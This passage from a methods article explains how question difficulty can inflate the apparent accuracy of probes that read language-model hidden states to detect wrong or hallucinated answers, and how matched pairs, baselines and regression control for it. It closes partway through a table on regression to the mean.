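On the first set, which had 599 puzzles, the hidden states seemed to add a great deal. But proof depth and prompt length alone reached 0.686 on the same answers, so difficulty could account for much of the gain. Kirin noticed this only after seeing the result, so generated a second set of 1,164 puzzles, all at depth 3 or 4, and fixed the analysis in advance. The question features in the new baseline were prompt length, proof depth, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. Kirin included the correct option because the hidden states already carried information about it after 48 tokens, although nobody would know the correct option for a new puzzle.

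For the second set, Kirin also had to correct an error in how the analysis combined the two sources of information. In the first two rows of the table, the hidden states alone score the same as both sources together. This is because Kirin had compressed the hidden states and the baseline features together by principal component analysis (PCA), which reduces many variables to the few combinations that vary most. The handful of baseline features had almost no influence next to 24,576 hidden-state numbers (in an earlier dataset they kept 0.011% of the weight), so the "combined" predictor was effectively the hidden-state probe alone.

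This hardly matters with a weak baseline, but with a strong one it would have made the hidden states look useless, because the gain in the last row would have been about 0.002 (0.683 minus 0.681). Kirin now compresses only the hidden states and adds the baseline features afterwards.

The corrected gain of 0.053 is still uncertain. It depends on how the software assigns questions to cross-validation folds, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random assignments.

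The evidence is clearer when both answers are to the same question. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of the 73 held-out pairs, which came from 43 questions (95% interval 64% to 83%). The baseline did so in 52%, and only token confidence could have contributed to that result, because the question features are the same for both answers. Kirin had planned this test before seeing the results. Later checks used every available pair, and the probe scored the correct answer higher in 71% of 237 pairs on the second set and 68% of 209 on the first. The 73 pairs are less than 0.2% of the 39,884 comparisons behind the pooled AUROC, so the pooled figure is practically no evidence of how the probe performs on them.

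Answer timing may explain these win rates. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the correct answer reached its conclusion later than the incorrect one. The probe's win rate was 76% in those pairs and only 52% in the rest. Timing alone separates correct from incorrect answers better than the probe does (AUROC 0.78 against 0.71). The conclusion nearly always came after the 48 tokens, so the probe did not detect it directly. It probably detects signs that the model is about to answer quickly, and quick answers to these puzzles are usually wrong. These signs carry information about the particular attempt, but they are narrower than a general signal of correctness.

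The information is available in the text as well as in the hidden states. The simple text classifier got 75% of the held-out pairs right. Kirin also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, on the prompt and the same 48 tokens, and it got 72% right. A second fine-tuned model, based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, got only 62% right, so the strength of a text baseline depends heavily on which model is used.

Two attempts to find the effect elsewhere were inconclusive. The first used 2,000 GSM8K problems. The model got about 95% of its finished answers right, so only 93 problems yielded pairs, 253 in total. The probe picked the correct answer in 53% of them, with an interval of 45% to 61%. Timing hardly separated correct from incorrect answers on GSM8K either, which is consistent with the probe depending on timing. The second attempt used the same logic puzzles with Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the model from which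 Ouro-RLTT was made. Fewer than half of its answers reached a conclusion, and most of the early text repeated or extended the list of options. The probe picked the correct answer in 57% of 102 pairs, with an interval of 46% to 67%. Both results are consistent with chance, but also with a modest real effect.

Kirin also tested whether a probe could choose the best of four finished answers. The results show how easily an irrelevant feature can take the place of difficulty as a confound. On 39 mixed questions, the probe chose a correct answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector using only features such as the answer's length and whether it had run out of tokens chose correctly 35 times. In 34 of the 39 questions, at least one of the four answers had no readable conclusion and so counted as wrong. Kirin then resampled until all four answers were readable. On 32 mixed questions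 from the new pool, the probe chose correctly 27 times and the simple selector 24 times, a difference too small to interpret.

### Hallucination detectors across and within questions

The detector study compared three trained methods, HARP, ACT-ViT and its own proposal, LOTUS, on a larger scale. All three use hidden states and score each answer separately. The study sampled ten answers per question from two models. It reported both kinds of AUROC on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and TyDiQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer. Each cell below gives the pooled AUROC first and the within-question AUROC (the win rate) second, in percent.

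| Model and benchmark | HARP | ACT-ViT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 77.5 / 67.8 | 85.4 / 78.5 | 87.8 / 82.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 79.6 / 67.8 | 89.1 / 83.5 | 89.2 / 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA | 79.9 / 82.7 | 82.8 / 81.9 | 87.9 / 88.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TyDiQA | 75.0 / 75.9 | 79.4 / 80.5 | 82.5 / 81.3 |

On TruthfulQA, every detector scored 6 to 12 points lower within questions than on the pooled test set, with the largest drop for HARP. On TyDiQA, the pooled and within-question figures were close. The passages in TyDiQA may leave less variation in difficulty for a detector to exploit, although the study did not test this. The size of a drop is only a rough guide to how much a detector relied on difficulty, because the pooled test set also included questions that the model got wrong all ten times, which cannot contribute to the within-question figure.

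All three detectors stayed well above 50% within questions, so they do detect something about individual answers. Correctness is the obvious candidate, but a detector could also improve its score by recognising unusual wording or length, because the study counted an answer as correct if its text was similar enough to a reference answer. A long but correct answer could fail that test.

*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* also includes a small matched-pair check. The hidden states of incorrect answers varied along more directions than those of correct answers, as measured by effective rank. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the effective rank was 2.0 to 2.2 times as high for the incorrect ones. With one correct and one incorrect answer from each question that had both, the ratio fell to 1.5 to 1.6. Part of the original difference therefore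 came from which questions the answers belonged to, but much of it remained after matching. The analysis covered one model and one benchmark.

### Ranking answers as a measure of knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues used the same comparison to define knowledge. For a given question and scoring method, a model's degree of knowledge, K, is the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Knowledge is perfect if K equals 1. They argue that classifying single statements as true or false is weaker evidence of knowledge, because a classifier can succeed by detecting uncertainty, and a model can be unsure of a wrong answer without knowing the right one.

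Researchers wanted to know whether models hold facts that they fail to express. The test set had about 1,700 questions on four relations that are hard to guess: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label and a book's author. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models and used a language model to label the distinct answers. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it by hand.

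One study compared a linear probe with three scores that use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The training data came mostly from questions the model could answer. Each question was paired with a correct and an incorrect answer, so that the probe would learn to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

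One example question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Adding the reference answer gave two correct and four incorrect answers, which form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The answer's probability ranked three pairs correctly, the "True" score ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

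The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its relative advantage over the best output-based score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Because K compares answers only within a question, difficulty cannot produce these results. However, in 56% of the questions all the sampled answers were wrong, so the only correct answer was one the researchers had added. A probe that could tell added answers from the model's own would do well on these questions. Likelihood would not help it do so. In training, the correct answer was the one the model produced by always choosing the most probable next token, and the incorrect answer was sampled at high temperature, so a probe that had learned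 to favour likely answers would have ranked the added answers low. The wording of the added answers might still distinguish them, because they come from a database.

The comparison with output probabilities is also uneven, because the probe learned from labelled examples while the three output-based scores had no training. Some of the 40% may reflect that training rather than knowledge missing from the output. The definition of hidden knowledge also requires the probe to beat every possible output-based score, and only three were compared.

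### Answers the model sampled and answers a benchmark supplied

Some studies have the model read a correct and an incorrect answer written by someone else, rather than sampling answers from it. Aiersilan (2026) did this in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, with three models and four datasets of up to 400 items each. For TruthfulQA, for example, he paired the correct option with a randomly chosen incorrect one. Linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.904 to 1.000.

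In this design, difficulty doesn't inflate even the pooled AUROC. If each question contributes exactly one correct and one incorrect answer, a score that depends only on the question has the same distribution for both labels, so its pooled AUROC is 0.5. Detectors that measure disagreement among freely sampled answers produce one score per prompt, whichever supplied answer is being tested, which explains why they never exceeded 0.541 in the study. Aiersilan therefore attributes their failure to the evaluation design and not to the detectors.

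Supplied answers also differ in ways other than correctness. In HaluEval, another of the four datasets, language models wrote the incorrect answers, so a probe can succeed by recognising their style. The probes scored at least 0.997 on this dataset. A much cruder signal, the spread of attention in the model's first layer, scored 0.87 to 0.94. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the supporting passage when the answer is true. But attention also tends to spread out over longer texts, so longer incorrect answers could produce the same pattern.

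The data split adds some uncertainty, because Aiersilan balanced it by label but did not keep the two answers to a question together, so one can be in the training set and the other in the test set. This probably inflates the scores less than it did for the hallucination detectors, because the two answers have opposite labels. Only a split by question could confirm that.

Supplied answers test whether hidden states distinguish true from false text as the model reads it, while sampled answers test whether they distinguish the model's own correct answers from its errors, which a monitor of a working model needs to do. A probe that succeeds on supplied answers may fail on sampled ones, because a model's own errors are often statements that it treats as plausible.

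### Which questions the design leaves out

Sampled pairs exist only for mixed questions, and these are not a random selection. With a true solve rate p and k independent answers, the chance that a question is mixed is

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

The average number of pairs per question, counting questions that give none, is k(k − 1)p(1 − p).

| True solve rate | Chance of being mixed, 4 answers | Chance of being mixed, 10 answers | Average number of pairs, 4 answers |
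|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | over 99% | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 59% | 89% | 1.9 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 40% | 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 4% | 10% | 0.1 |

The same figures apply to hard questions, with each solve rate p replaced by 1 − p. Sampling more answers makes more questions mixed, but some questions still have more influence than others on a win rate that pools all pairs. A question with a solve rate of 0.5 gives about five times as many pairs as one with a rate of 0.95, for any k. Computing a win rate for each question and then averaging these rates reduces the imbalance.

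This comparison can exclude most questions. Kirin's 237 pairs came from 130 of 1,164 logic puzzles, and the GSM8K pairs came from 93 of 2,000 problems. An interval of plus or minus 5 points around a win rate near 70% requires about 320 mixed questions with one pair each. If 11% of questions are mixed, as in the logic puzzles, the researcher has to start with about 2,900.

The missing questions also include some of the most important ones. A model with a firm misconception, like the one that chooses "same speed" for the rolling ball in all twenty attempts, gives no pairs for that question. Questions that the model always gets right give no pairs either. A high win rate on mixed questions is therefore only weak evidence that the probe would detect an error the model makes every time. Adding a correct answer by hand, as Gekhman and colleagues did, brings back the questions that the model always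 gets wrong, but it mixes sampled and supplied answers.

The design also cannot evaluate a probe that reads the hidden state before the answer begins, since the probe scores both answers the same and its win rate is always 50%. Such a probe might still detect something other than difficulty, such as whether the model knows the particular fact, which is also the same for both answers. To find out, a researcher has to compare different questions that are equally difficult.

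## Matching different questions on difficulty

Pairing different questions is also necessary if the label describes the question itself, such as whether the model has learned a particular fact, because each question then has only one label. A poor measure of difficulty makes the comparison less reliable, because the paired questions may still differ in difficulty.

Statisticians use this kind of matching when they cannot assign people to treatments at random, and most of their procedure carries over to probing.

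### The procedure

1. Choose the measures of difficulty and the matching rule before seeing any probe scores. A researcher who chooses afterwards can try several rules and keep the one that gives the preferred result.
2. Pair each positive example with a negative example of equal or similar difficulty.
3. Discard every example that has no partner.
4. Check that difficulty has the same distribution among the remaining positive and negative examples.
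5. Compute the share of pairs in which the probe scores the positive example higher, and test it with a method that respects the pairing.

For a correctness probe, the best measure in step 1 is usually the model's own solve rate, estimated from a separate batch of attempts.

The simplest rule for step 2 is to sort the examples into strata, such as bands of solve rate within each subject, and pair positives with negatives at random within each stratum. This requires no assumption about how difficulty affects the hidden states, but it ignores differences in difficulty within a stratum. Suppose the 500 hard questions in the earlier worked example consist of 250 with a solve rate of 0.6 and 250 with a solve rate of 0.2. Their average is still 0.4, but a probe that distinguishes these two groups only by difficulty has an AUROC of 0.71 within the hard stratum. Narrower strata reduce this problem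 but leave more examples unpaired.

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each positive example with the unused negative example closest in difficulty, without using fixed bands. It rejects the pair if the gap exceeds a set maximum, called the caliper. The caliper should suit the precision of the difficulty measure. With eight attempts per question, measured solve rates move in steps of 0.125, so a caliper of 0.05 accepts only pairs with identical measured rates, and their true rates may still differ.

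With several measures, few examples agree on all of them. The usual solution is to match on the propensity score, which is the probability that an example is positive given its measured features x:

e(x) = P(label = 1 | x).

For a correctness label, the propensity score is the chance of a correct answer as predicted from the question, which is the same quantity that a difficulty baseline estimates. The true solve rate would be the ideal propensity score, but no one can observe it, so researchers usually estimate the score with logistic regression. Matching on the score tends to balance all the features on average, although the two questions in a pair may still look quite different, with one long and simple and the other short and intricate. Researchers should fit the regression on different questions from those it scores, because a regression with many features can partly memorise the labels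 and give very different scores to questions that would be good matches.

### The worked example after matching

In the worked example, the model answers 500 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 500 hard ones with 40% accuracy. Exact matching within the two strata gives the following pairs.

| Stratum | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Pairs | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 450 | 50 | 50 | 400 correct |
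| Hard | 200 | 300 | 200 | 100 incorrect |
| Both | 650 | 350 | 250 | 500 |

The score that detects only difficulty ties on every pair, so its win rate falls to 50%.

Matching also changes the mix of questions. Hard questions made up half of the original data but make up 80% of the pairs. If a probe's win rate is 80% on the easy pairs and 55% on the hard ones, its overall win rate is 60%, but weighting the two strata equally would make it 67.5%. Both figures are correct for different mixes of questions, so a study should report the strata separately as well as together. Repeating the random pairing many times and averaging the results makes them depend less on which 50 of the 450 correct answers to easy questions were kept.

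### Checking the balance

The standard summary of balance is the standardised mean difference,

d = (m₁ − m₀) / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2),

where m₁ and m₀ are the average difficulty of the positive and negative examples, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations. In the worked example its size is 1.34 before matching and 0 afterwards. A common rule of thumb accepts values below 0.1. If difficulty has a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, a score that reads difficulty perfectly has an AUROC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 0.1 therefore leaves an AUROC of about 0.53, which is small but could matter for a probe that scores 0.55.

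Two groups can have the same average difficulty but different distributions. If all the correct answers come from questions of medium difficulty, and the incorrect ones come half from very easy questions and half from very hard ones, d can be zero even though difficulty completely separates the groups. Histograms or quantiles of each measure would reveal this. It also helps to compare the groups on features not used in the matching, such as topic.

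Many studies test whether the groups differ significantly and treat a non-significant result as proof of balance. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) used a rule of this kind in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*. They removed samples until the correlation between the confounder and the label had a p-value above 0.1, but noted that a non-significant correlation does not imply independence.

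The result of a significance test for a difference in difficulty depends on the sample size as well as on the imbalance. With 50 examples in each group, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations has a p-value just above 0.1, so the data would pass. Yet a score that measures difficulty perfectly would still separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.59. With 5,000 examples in each group, a harmless difference of 0.05 standard deviations would fail. Matching discards data, which by itself makes the test easier to pass.

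A more direct check is to run the planned analysis on difficulty itself. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The same analysis approach*, recommend this for brain imaging. They apply the main analysis unchanged to the experimental design variables, control data and simulated data. In a probing study, the researcher would replace the probe's score with each measure of difficulty and compute the win rate on the same pairs. A win rate well away from 50% means the matching has failed. A classifier trained on the questions' features, with the same data split, can show whether a combination of them still predicts the label.

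### Matching the training set, the test set or both

Matching only the test set shows whether an existing probe detects anything besides difficulty. This is the natural way to check a published probe or one already in use. But if the probe fails, the hidden states may still contain the target signal. The probe was trained on unmatched data, where difficulty may have been the easiest way to predict the label, so it may never have learned the weaker target signal.

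Matching only the training set removes this incentive, because difficulty no longer predicts the label there. Testing the probe on ordinary questions then shows how well it performs on the mix of questions found in actual use. But that score is not evidence of a signal beyond difficulty, because the direction the probe learned may still correlate with difficulty in the hidden states, and that correlation would raise the score on an unmatched test set.

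Matching both sets is the cleanest way to test whether a linear probe can read something other than difficulty from the hidden states, but it leaves much less data. In the worked example, 500 answers remain for training and testing together. A probe with several thousand inputs and only 250 training answers may perform poorly even when a signal exists, so a null result is weak evidence that the signal is absent.

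Cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, can unbalance the training data. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, and the researcher holds out one answer at a time. Holding out a correct answer leaves a majority of incorrect ones for training, and vice versa, so a classifier that always predicts the majority label scores 0% instead of 50%. Difficulty can have the same effect. If the held-out answer is correct and belongs to an easy question, the remaining easy questions have more incorrect answers than correct ones, so a probe learns to associate easy questions with incorrect answers. Görgen and colleagues warn that traditional balanced designs can produce both inflated and below-chance accuracies under cross-validation. Keeping both members of a pair in the same part of the data avoids this imbalance. Snoek and colleagues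 instead redrew the division at random until every part was balanced.

### Testing the result

The simplest test for matched pairs is the sign test. It counts the pairs in which the probe scores the positive example higher and compares the count with what fair coin tosses would give. With 250 pairs, a win rate of about 57% is significant at the 5% level. For a true win rate w, the number of independent pairs needed for an 80% chance of a significant result is approximately

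n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w))) / (w − 0.5)]².

| True win rate | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

The 250 pairs in the worked example are enough to detect an overall win rate of 60%. A test on the 50 easy pairs alone would detect that win rate only about 24% of the time, so a null result in that stratum would be weak evidence that there is no effect.

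A permutation test can use the examples that one-to-one matching discards. The researcher shuffles the labels within each stratum and recalculates the AUROC. As in the earlier control, this preserves the link between labels and difficulty. After many shuffles, the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled results at least as high as the real one) / (1 + the number of shuffles). If the probe was trained on the same data, the researcher should retrain it after each shuffle, because otherwise the test doesn't account for the probe's ability to fit chance patterns.

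Both tests need changes if the examples are not independent. The same question may appear in several pairs, or many questions may come from one template. If each question contributes m pairs whose results have a correlation of ρ, the required number of pairs rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five pairs per question and a correlation of 0.3, the number of pairs needed rises from 194 to about 430. To calculate a confidence interval, the researcher can resample whole questions or templates, as in the same-question design. When the pairs are made of different questions, all pairs that share a question have to be in the same group, or the groups will not be independent.

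### Matched controls for word categories

The same methods work for confounders other than difficulty. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen et al., 2026) used several of them in a study of how language models develop during training. A model's final layer has one vector, or row, for each token in the vocabulary. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its last hidden state by each row, and the products determine the tokens' probabilities. The study tested when these rows begin to reflect word categories, such as nouns for animals. It trained a separate linear probe for each of 35 categories on the rows of Pythia-160M, a small open model with public checkpoints from throughout its training.

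Median accuracy, with both classes weighted equally, rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end. But words in a category may also be similar in frequency or length, and a row's norm (the length of the vector) may differ between common and rare words. A probe could use any of these features without detecting meaning.

He and colleagues therefore compared the probes with three controls. The first was a probe given only the token's frequency, length, norm, spacing and type. The second replaced each category with random sets of tokens matched on these features. For the third, they sorted the tokens into bins by the same features and shuffled the category labels within each bin (permutation within strata).

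The probe on simple features predicted some categories well early in training, so a comparison with chance would have been misleading. By step 512, 33 of the 35 categories exceeded the 95th percentile of both the matched-set and the shuffled-label results, and by step 1,000 all 35 did. Keeping variants of a word, such as "dog" and "Dog", on the same side of the data split lowered the final median accuracy only from 0.874 to 0.841. These controls make the measured features an unlikely explanation for the results, although the tokens in a bin can still differ slightly in frequency or length.

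In another part of the study, He and colleagues compared how strongly the model preferred a correct answer over an incorrect one. They used a caliper, keeping only answer pairs whose row norms differed by a factor of at most about 1.65. This limits the influence of norm on the comparison but does not remove it.

### Questions that match by construction

A researcher who can write the questions may not need to search for existing ones of matching difficulty. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) constructed matched questions for two tasks.

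The logic task is to decide whether a conclusion follows from given premises. It uses 30 proof structures of 8 to 16 steps, each written out in 20 subject areas, which gives 600 sets of premises. Each set appears once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, a false conclusion that differs from the true one by a single edit. Any score that depends only on the premises, such as proof length, therefore has an AUROC of 0.5.

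Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on its hidden states distinguished true from false conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on proof structures held out from the probe's training. Villuri and colleagues calculated the 95% interval, 0.950 to 0.976, by resampling the 30 structures rather than individual questions. Their permutation test shuffled labels within each structure.

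Single-edit foils are imperfectly matched because most reverse a statement by adding or removing a negation. A measure of word overlap alone reached 0.759. The study therefore also tested 73 foils that rearrange the words of the true conclusion, nearly all without changing any. The probe still reached 0.897 on these, so word choice alone cannot explain its success.

This example also shows why the solve rate is not always the right variable for matching. The model always answered "yes", so its solve rate was 100% on true conclusions and 0% on false ones. Matching on solve rate would leave no pairs, even though the two versions share their premises and differ by only one edit. The solve rate here depended only on the label, so it is a poor measure of how hard the logic is.

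The maze task has tighter controls on the wording. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model judges whether a stated final position is correct. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps. The true and false positions therefore cover the same set of coordinates, and a probe given only the stated position scored exactly 0.500.

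On paths too long for the model to follow, the probe on hidden states reached only 0.58, so the design did not produce a high score where the model could not do the task. On paths of two or three steps, the probe reached 0.70, while the model's relative preference for "yes" over "no" reached 0.59. The probe's higher score on short paths need not mean that the model computed the exact endpoint, since a rough sense of direction would rule out some false positions.

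### Adjusting for difficulty instead of matching

Instead of matching, a researcher can measure what the hidden states add to a difficulty baseline, or regress difficulty out of the hidden states before training the probe. To regress it out, the researcher takes each number X in the hidden state, fits

X = a + bC + error,

where C is difficulty, and then replaces X with X − a − bC. The three approaches rest on different assumptions.

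| Approach | Main assumptions | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | The measures capture difficulty, and both labels occur at similar levels of it | Discards data and changes the mix of questions |
| Difficulty baseline | The measures capture difficulty, and the baseline model uses them well | Any difficulty that the baseline misses can look like added value |
| Regressing difficulty out | The measures capture difficulty, and its effect on each hidden-state number is linear | Leaves curved effects in place and can remove part of the target signal |

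Difficulty would have a curved effect if, for example, some number in the hidden state were high for easy and hard questions and low for medium ones. The number's linear relationship with difficulty could be zero, so linear regression would leave it unchanged. Matching doesn't require a model of this relationship, but it leaves few pairs if almost all easy answers are correct and almost all hard ones are incorrect. Regression still gives an estimate in that case, mainly by relying on its assumption of a straight line.

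When a study adds difficulty to the probe's inputs, the useful measure is how much the combined predictor improves on the baseline alone. Snoek and colleagues point out that the combined predictor's accuracy cannot show which input was responsible. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this improvement for two models on cybersecurity questions. In the recall task, the models had to supply official identifiers for attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer containing a nonexistent identifier counted as wrong. The other task was multiple choice.

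Their baseline covered much more than difficulty. It combined the answer's identity, format and text, the token probabilities, the agreement among repeated samples, and the wording of the prompt. They trained a separate predictor for each kind of information, then combined the predictors' scores. The hidden states added only one more score. This avoids the problem in Kirin's first analysis, where thousands of hidden-state numbers overwhelmed a few baseline features.

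| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 (0.001 to 0.003) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 (0.001 to 0.008) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 (0.019 to 0.039) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 (0.045 to 0.075) |

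Used alone, the hidden states performed best in the recall task, but they added least there because the baseline was already close to perfect. The identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 in that task for the Qwen model. A probe's score on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to a baseline.

The gain also depends on how complete the baseline is. Llama's responses often included an explanation, but the multiple-choice baseline originally contained only the text of the selected option. When Li and colleagues added the full response, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing the token probabilities and sampling signals from the baseline increased the gain but lowered the accuracy of the combined predictor, so a large gain can reflect a weak baseline.

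Difficulty could still explain all four gains in the table, even though their intervals are above zero. The baseline represented the prompt by counts of words and short character sequences, which may miss much of what makes a question hard. Agreement among repeated samples may capture some of what the counts miss, but samples can also agree on a wrong answer. On the multiple-choice questions, which had one evaluated answer each, the hidden states may have added a better estimate of difficulty.

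### The debate over brain decoders

Brain researchers faced nearly the same problem before language-model probing became common. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. Researchers train a decoder, the equivalent of a probe, on the pattern of activity in a brain region. Several studies trained decoders to identify which rule a person was using to choose responses, and took the decoders' success as evidence that the region represents the rule.

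Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, argued that differences in difficulty could explain such results even when the rules were equally hard on average. Suppose half the volunteers find rule A harder and the other half find rule B harder. In a region that becomes more active with effort, the differences cancel when researchers average them across volunteers, so a conventional analysis finds nothing. But researchers usually train a separate decoder for each volunteer, and each decoder can use the level of effort to identify the rule. Its accuracy is above chance whichever rule was harder, so averaging the accuracies does not cancel the effect.

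Discover, a science magazine, illustrated the argument with a task of imagining apples and bananas. People might find it easier to imagine whichever fruit they had eaten for breakfast. A decoder could then tell the two fruits apart by detecting how hard each person was concentrating, and researchers could mistake this for finding where the brain represents fruit.

In their own experiment, Todd and colleagues found that standard decoding seemed to reveal rules in the prefrontal cortex, while conventional analysis showed no effect. When they controlled for reaction time, a rough measure of how difficult each person found each rule, the decoding results disappeared.

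Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, replied with data in which reaction time made almost no difference. They compared two ways of removing its effect and could still decode the rule after applying either one. They accepted that decoders are more sensitive to confounders than conventional methods, but did not consider this a reason to prefer a less sensitive method.

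The two findings are compatible, because the size of the confound depends on how much reaction times differ between rules in a particular experiment. Even if the results from one dataset hold up after controlling for reaction time, the results from another may still be confounded. If the rule itself affects how quickly people respond, controlling for reaction time may also remove part of the genuine signal.

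Before the debate, few fMRI studies had made this correction. A survey of 170 studies, cited in *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter*, found that only 9% explicitly modelled reaction time. Some later decoding studies include the correction as a standard step. For example, *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules* accounts for reaction time on every trial when estimating brain activity.

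Averaging difficulty across models can mislead a study that trains a separate probe for each language model. If one of two question sets is harder for half the models and easier for the rest, the sets can have the same average difficulty, but each model's probe can still tell them apart by difficulty. The balance check therefore has to use each model's own solve rates.

Snoek and colleagues tested which corrections for confounders are reliable. They trained decoders to identify the gender of 217 people from brain scans, with brain size as the confounder, and also ran simulations in which they knew the true signal. Removing people until brain size and gender were no longer significantly correlated made the decoders look too accurate. Using the simulations, they traced this to the method's tendency to remove people who were hard to classify.

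This result is a reason for caution about matching, but random pairing within strata partly avoids the problem. The answers that remain are a random sample of those with the same label in the same stratum, so for a fixed probe, discarding the others does not bias the win rate within a stratum. It does change the weight of each stratum in the total. Repeatedly removing examples until a test is no longer significant does not guarantee an unbiased win rate within a stratum.

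Regressing brain size out of the whole dataset before cross-validation had the opposite effect and sometimes pushed accuracy significantly below chance. The regression removes accidental correlations as well as real ones, which can leave the features less correlated with the label than random data would be. If a feature's correlation with the label is close to zero in the whole dataset, a positive correlation in the training part tends to come with a negative one in the test part, so the decoder learns a pattern that reverses when it is tested. In the simulations, the bias grew with the number of features and with the correlation between the confounder and the label. Hidden states usually have thousands of dimensions, so probing studies are likely to be vulnerable to this bias.

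The bias disappeared when Snoek and colleagues estimated the regression on the training data alone and applied the same coefficients to the test data. In the journal version (2019), they conclude that, of the methods they tested, only this one appears to control for confounders properly. Their result supports splitting the data before estimating the regression, but the method still assumes a linear effect, so a probing study that regresses out difficulty also has to check for nonlinear effects.

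## What a result on matched pairs establishes

When a probe succeeds on matched pairs, researchers usually conclude that difficulty alone can't explain its success. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The measure of difficulty captures how hard each question is for the model under study.
2. The positive and negative examples really are equal on it, apart from differences that average out.
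3. Matching did not create a new difference between them.
4. Matching did not remove the target signal.
5. The probe still scores the positive examples higher on questions outside its training set.

The first two premises hold by construction when each pair is a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. If the pairs match different questions, the researcher has to defend all five premises.

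Suppose a model sometimes hedges, for instance by adding "I'm not certain", and a probe predicts hedging from the hidden state at the end of the question. The model hedges more on hard questions, so a researcher pairs each hedged question with an unhedged one that has the same measured solve rate. The probe scores the hedged question higher in 165 of 250 pairs, or 66%.

### Whether the measure captures the model's difficulty

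Two items matched on a measure such as human ratings or IRT difficulty can still differ in difficulty for the model under study. The best way to address this is to match on the model's own solve rate.

This reply is nearly complete for a correctness probe but less complete for a hedging probe. A model may get one question right half the time because it wavers between two names, and another right half the time because it makes mistakes in a long calculation. If it hedges only about the names, a probe can separate the two questions even though their solve rates are equal. The probe then detects more than the solve rate, but a critic could still call the difference a kind of difficulty. The conclusion should therefore name the measure, as in "the solve rate does not explain this result", rather than claim to rule out every kind of difficulty.

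### Regression to the mean

Even with the right measure, questions matched on measured solve rate can differ in true solve rate. Suppose the hedged questions have an average true solve rate of 0.4 and the unhedged ones 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each pool. The researcher matches questions at a measured rate of 0.55. That is high for a hedged question and low for an unhedged one, so chance probably raised some of the hedged measurements and lowered some of the unhedged ones. On new attempts, each group's solve rate will tend to move back towards the average of its own pool.

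The size of this effect follows from a shrinkage formula. For a pool with mean m and standard deviation s, and a measured rate x from k attempts,

expected true rate = m + r(x − m), where r = s² / (s² + e²) and e² = (m(1 − m) − s²) / k.

Here e² is the average sampling variance, and r is the reliability of the measured rate. The formula is exact if the true rates follow a beta distribution, and otherwise it gives the best straight-line estimate.

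With eight attempts, the hedged pool has e² = (0.24 − 0.0225)/8 = 0.027, so its reliability r is 0.45 and the expected true rate is 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.15, or 0.47. For the unhedged pool, r is 0.49 and the expected true rate is 0.7 − 0.49 × 0.15, or 0.63. Questions matched at an observed rate of 0.55 therefore differ in true rate by about 0.16 on average. (Eight attempts can't give a rate of exactly 0.55, but the gap is also about 0.16 at the nearest possible values, 0.5 and 0.625.) With 64 attempts, the reliabilities rise to 0.87 and 0.88, the expected true rates are 0.53 and 0.57, and the gap falls to about 0.04.

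The table shows how these gaps affect a score that detects only difficulty. The last row assumes that the score correlates with the true solve rate at 0.64 across both pools, the highest correlation that Lugoloobi and colleagues found for probes of this kind. The win rates are approximate and assume normal distributions.

| | Before matching | Matched, 8 attempts | Matched, 64 attempts |
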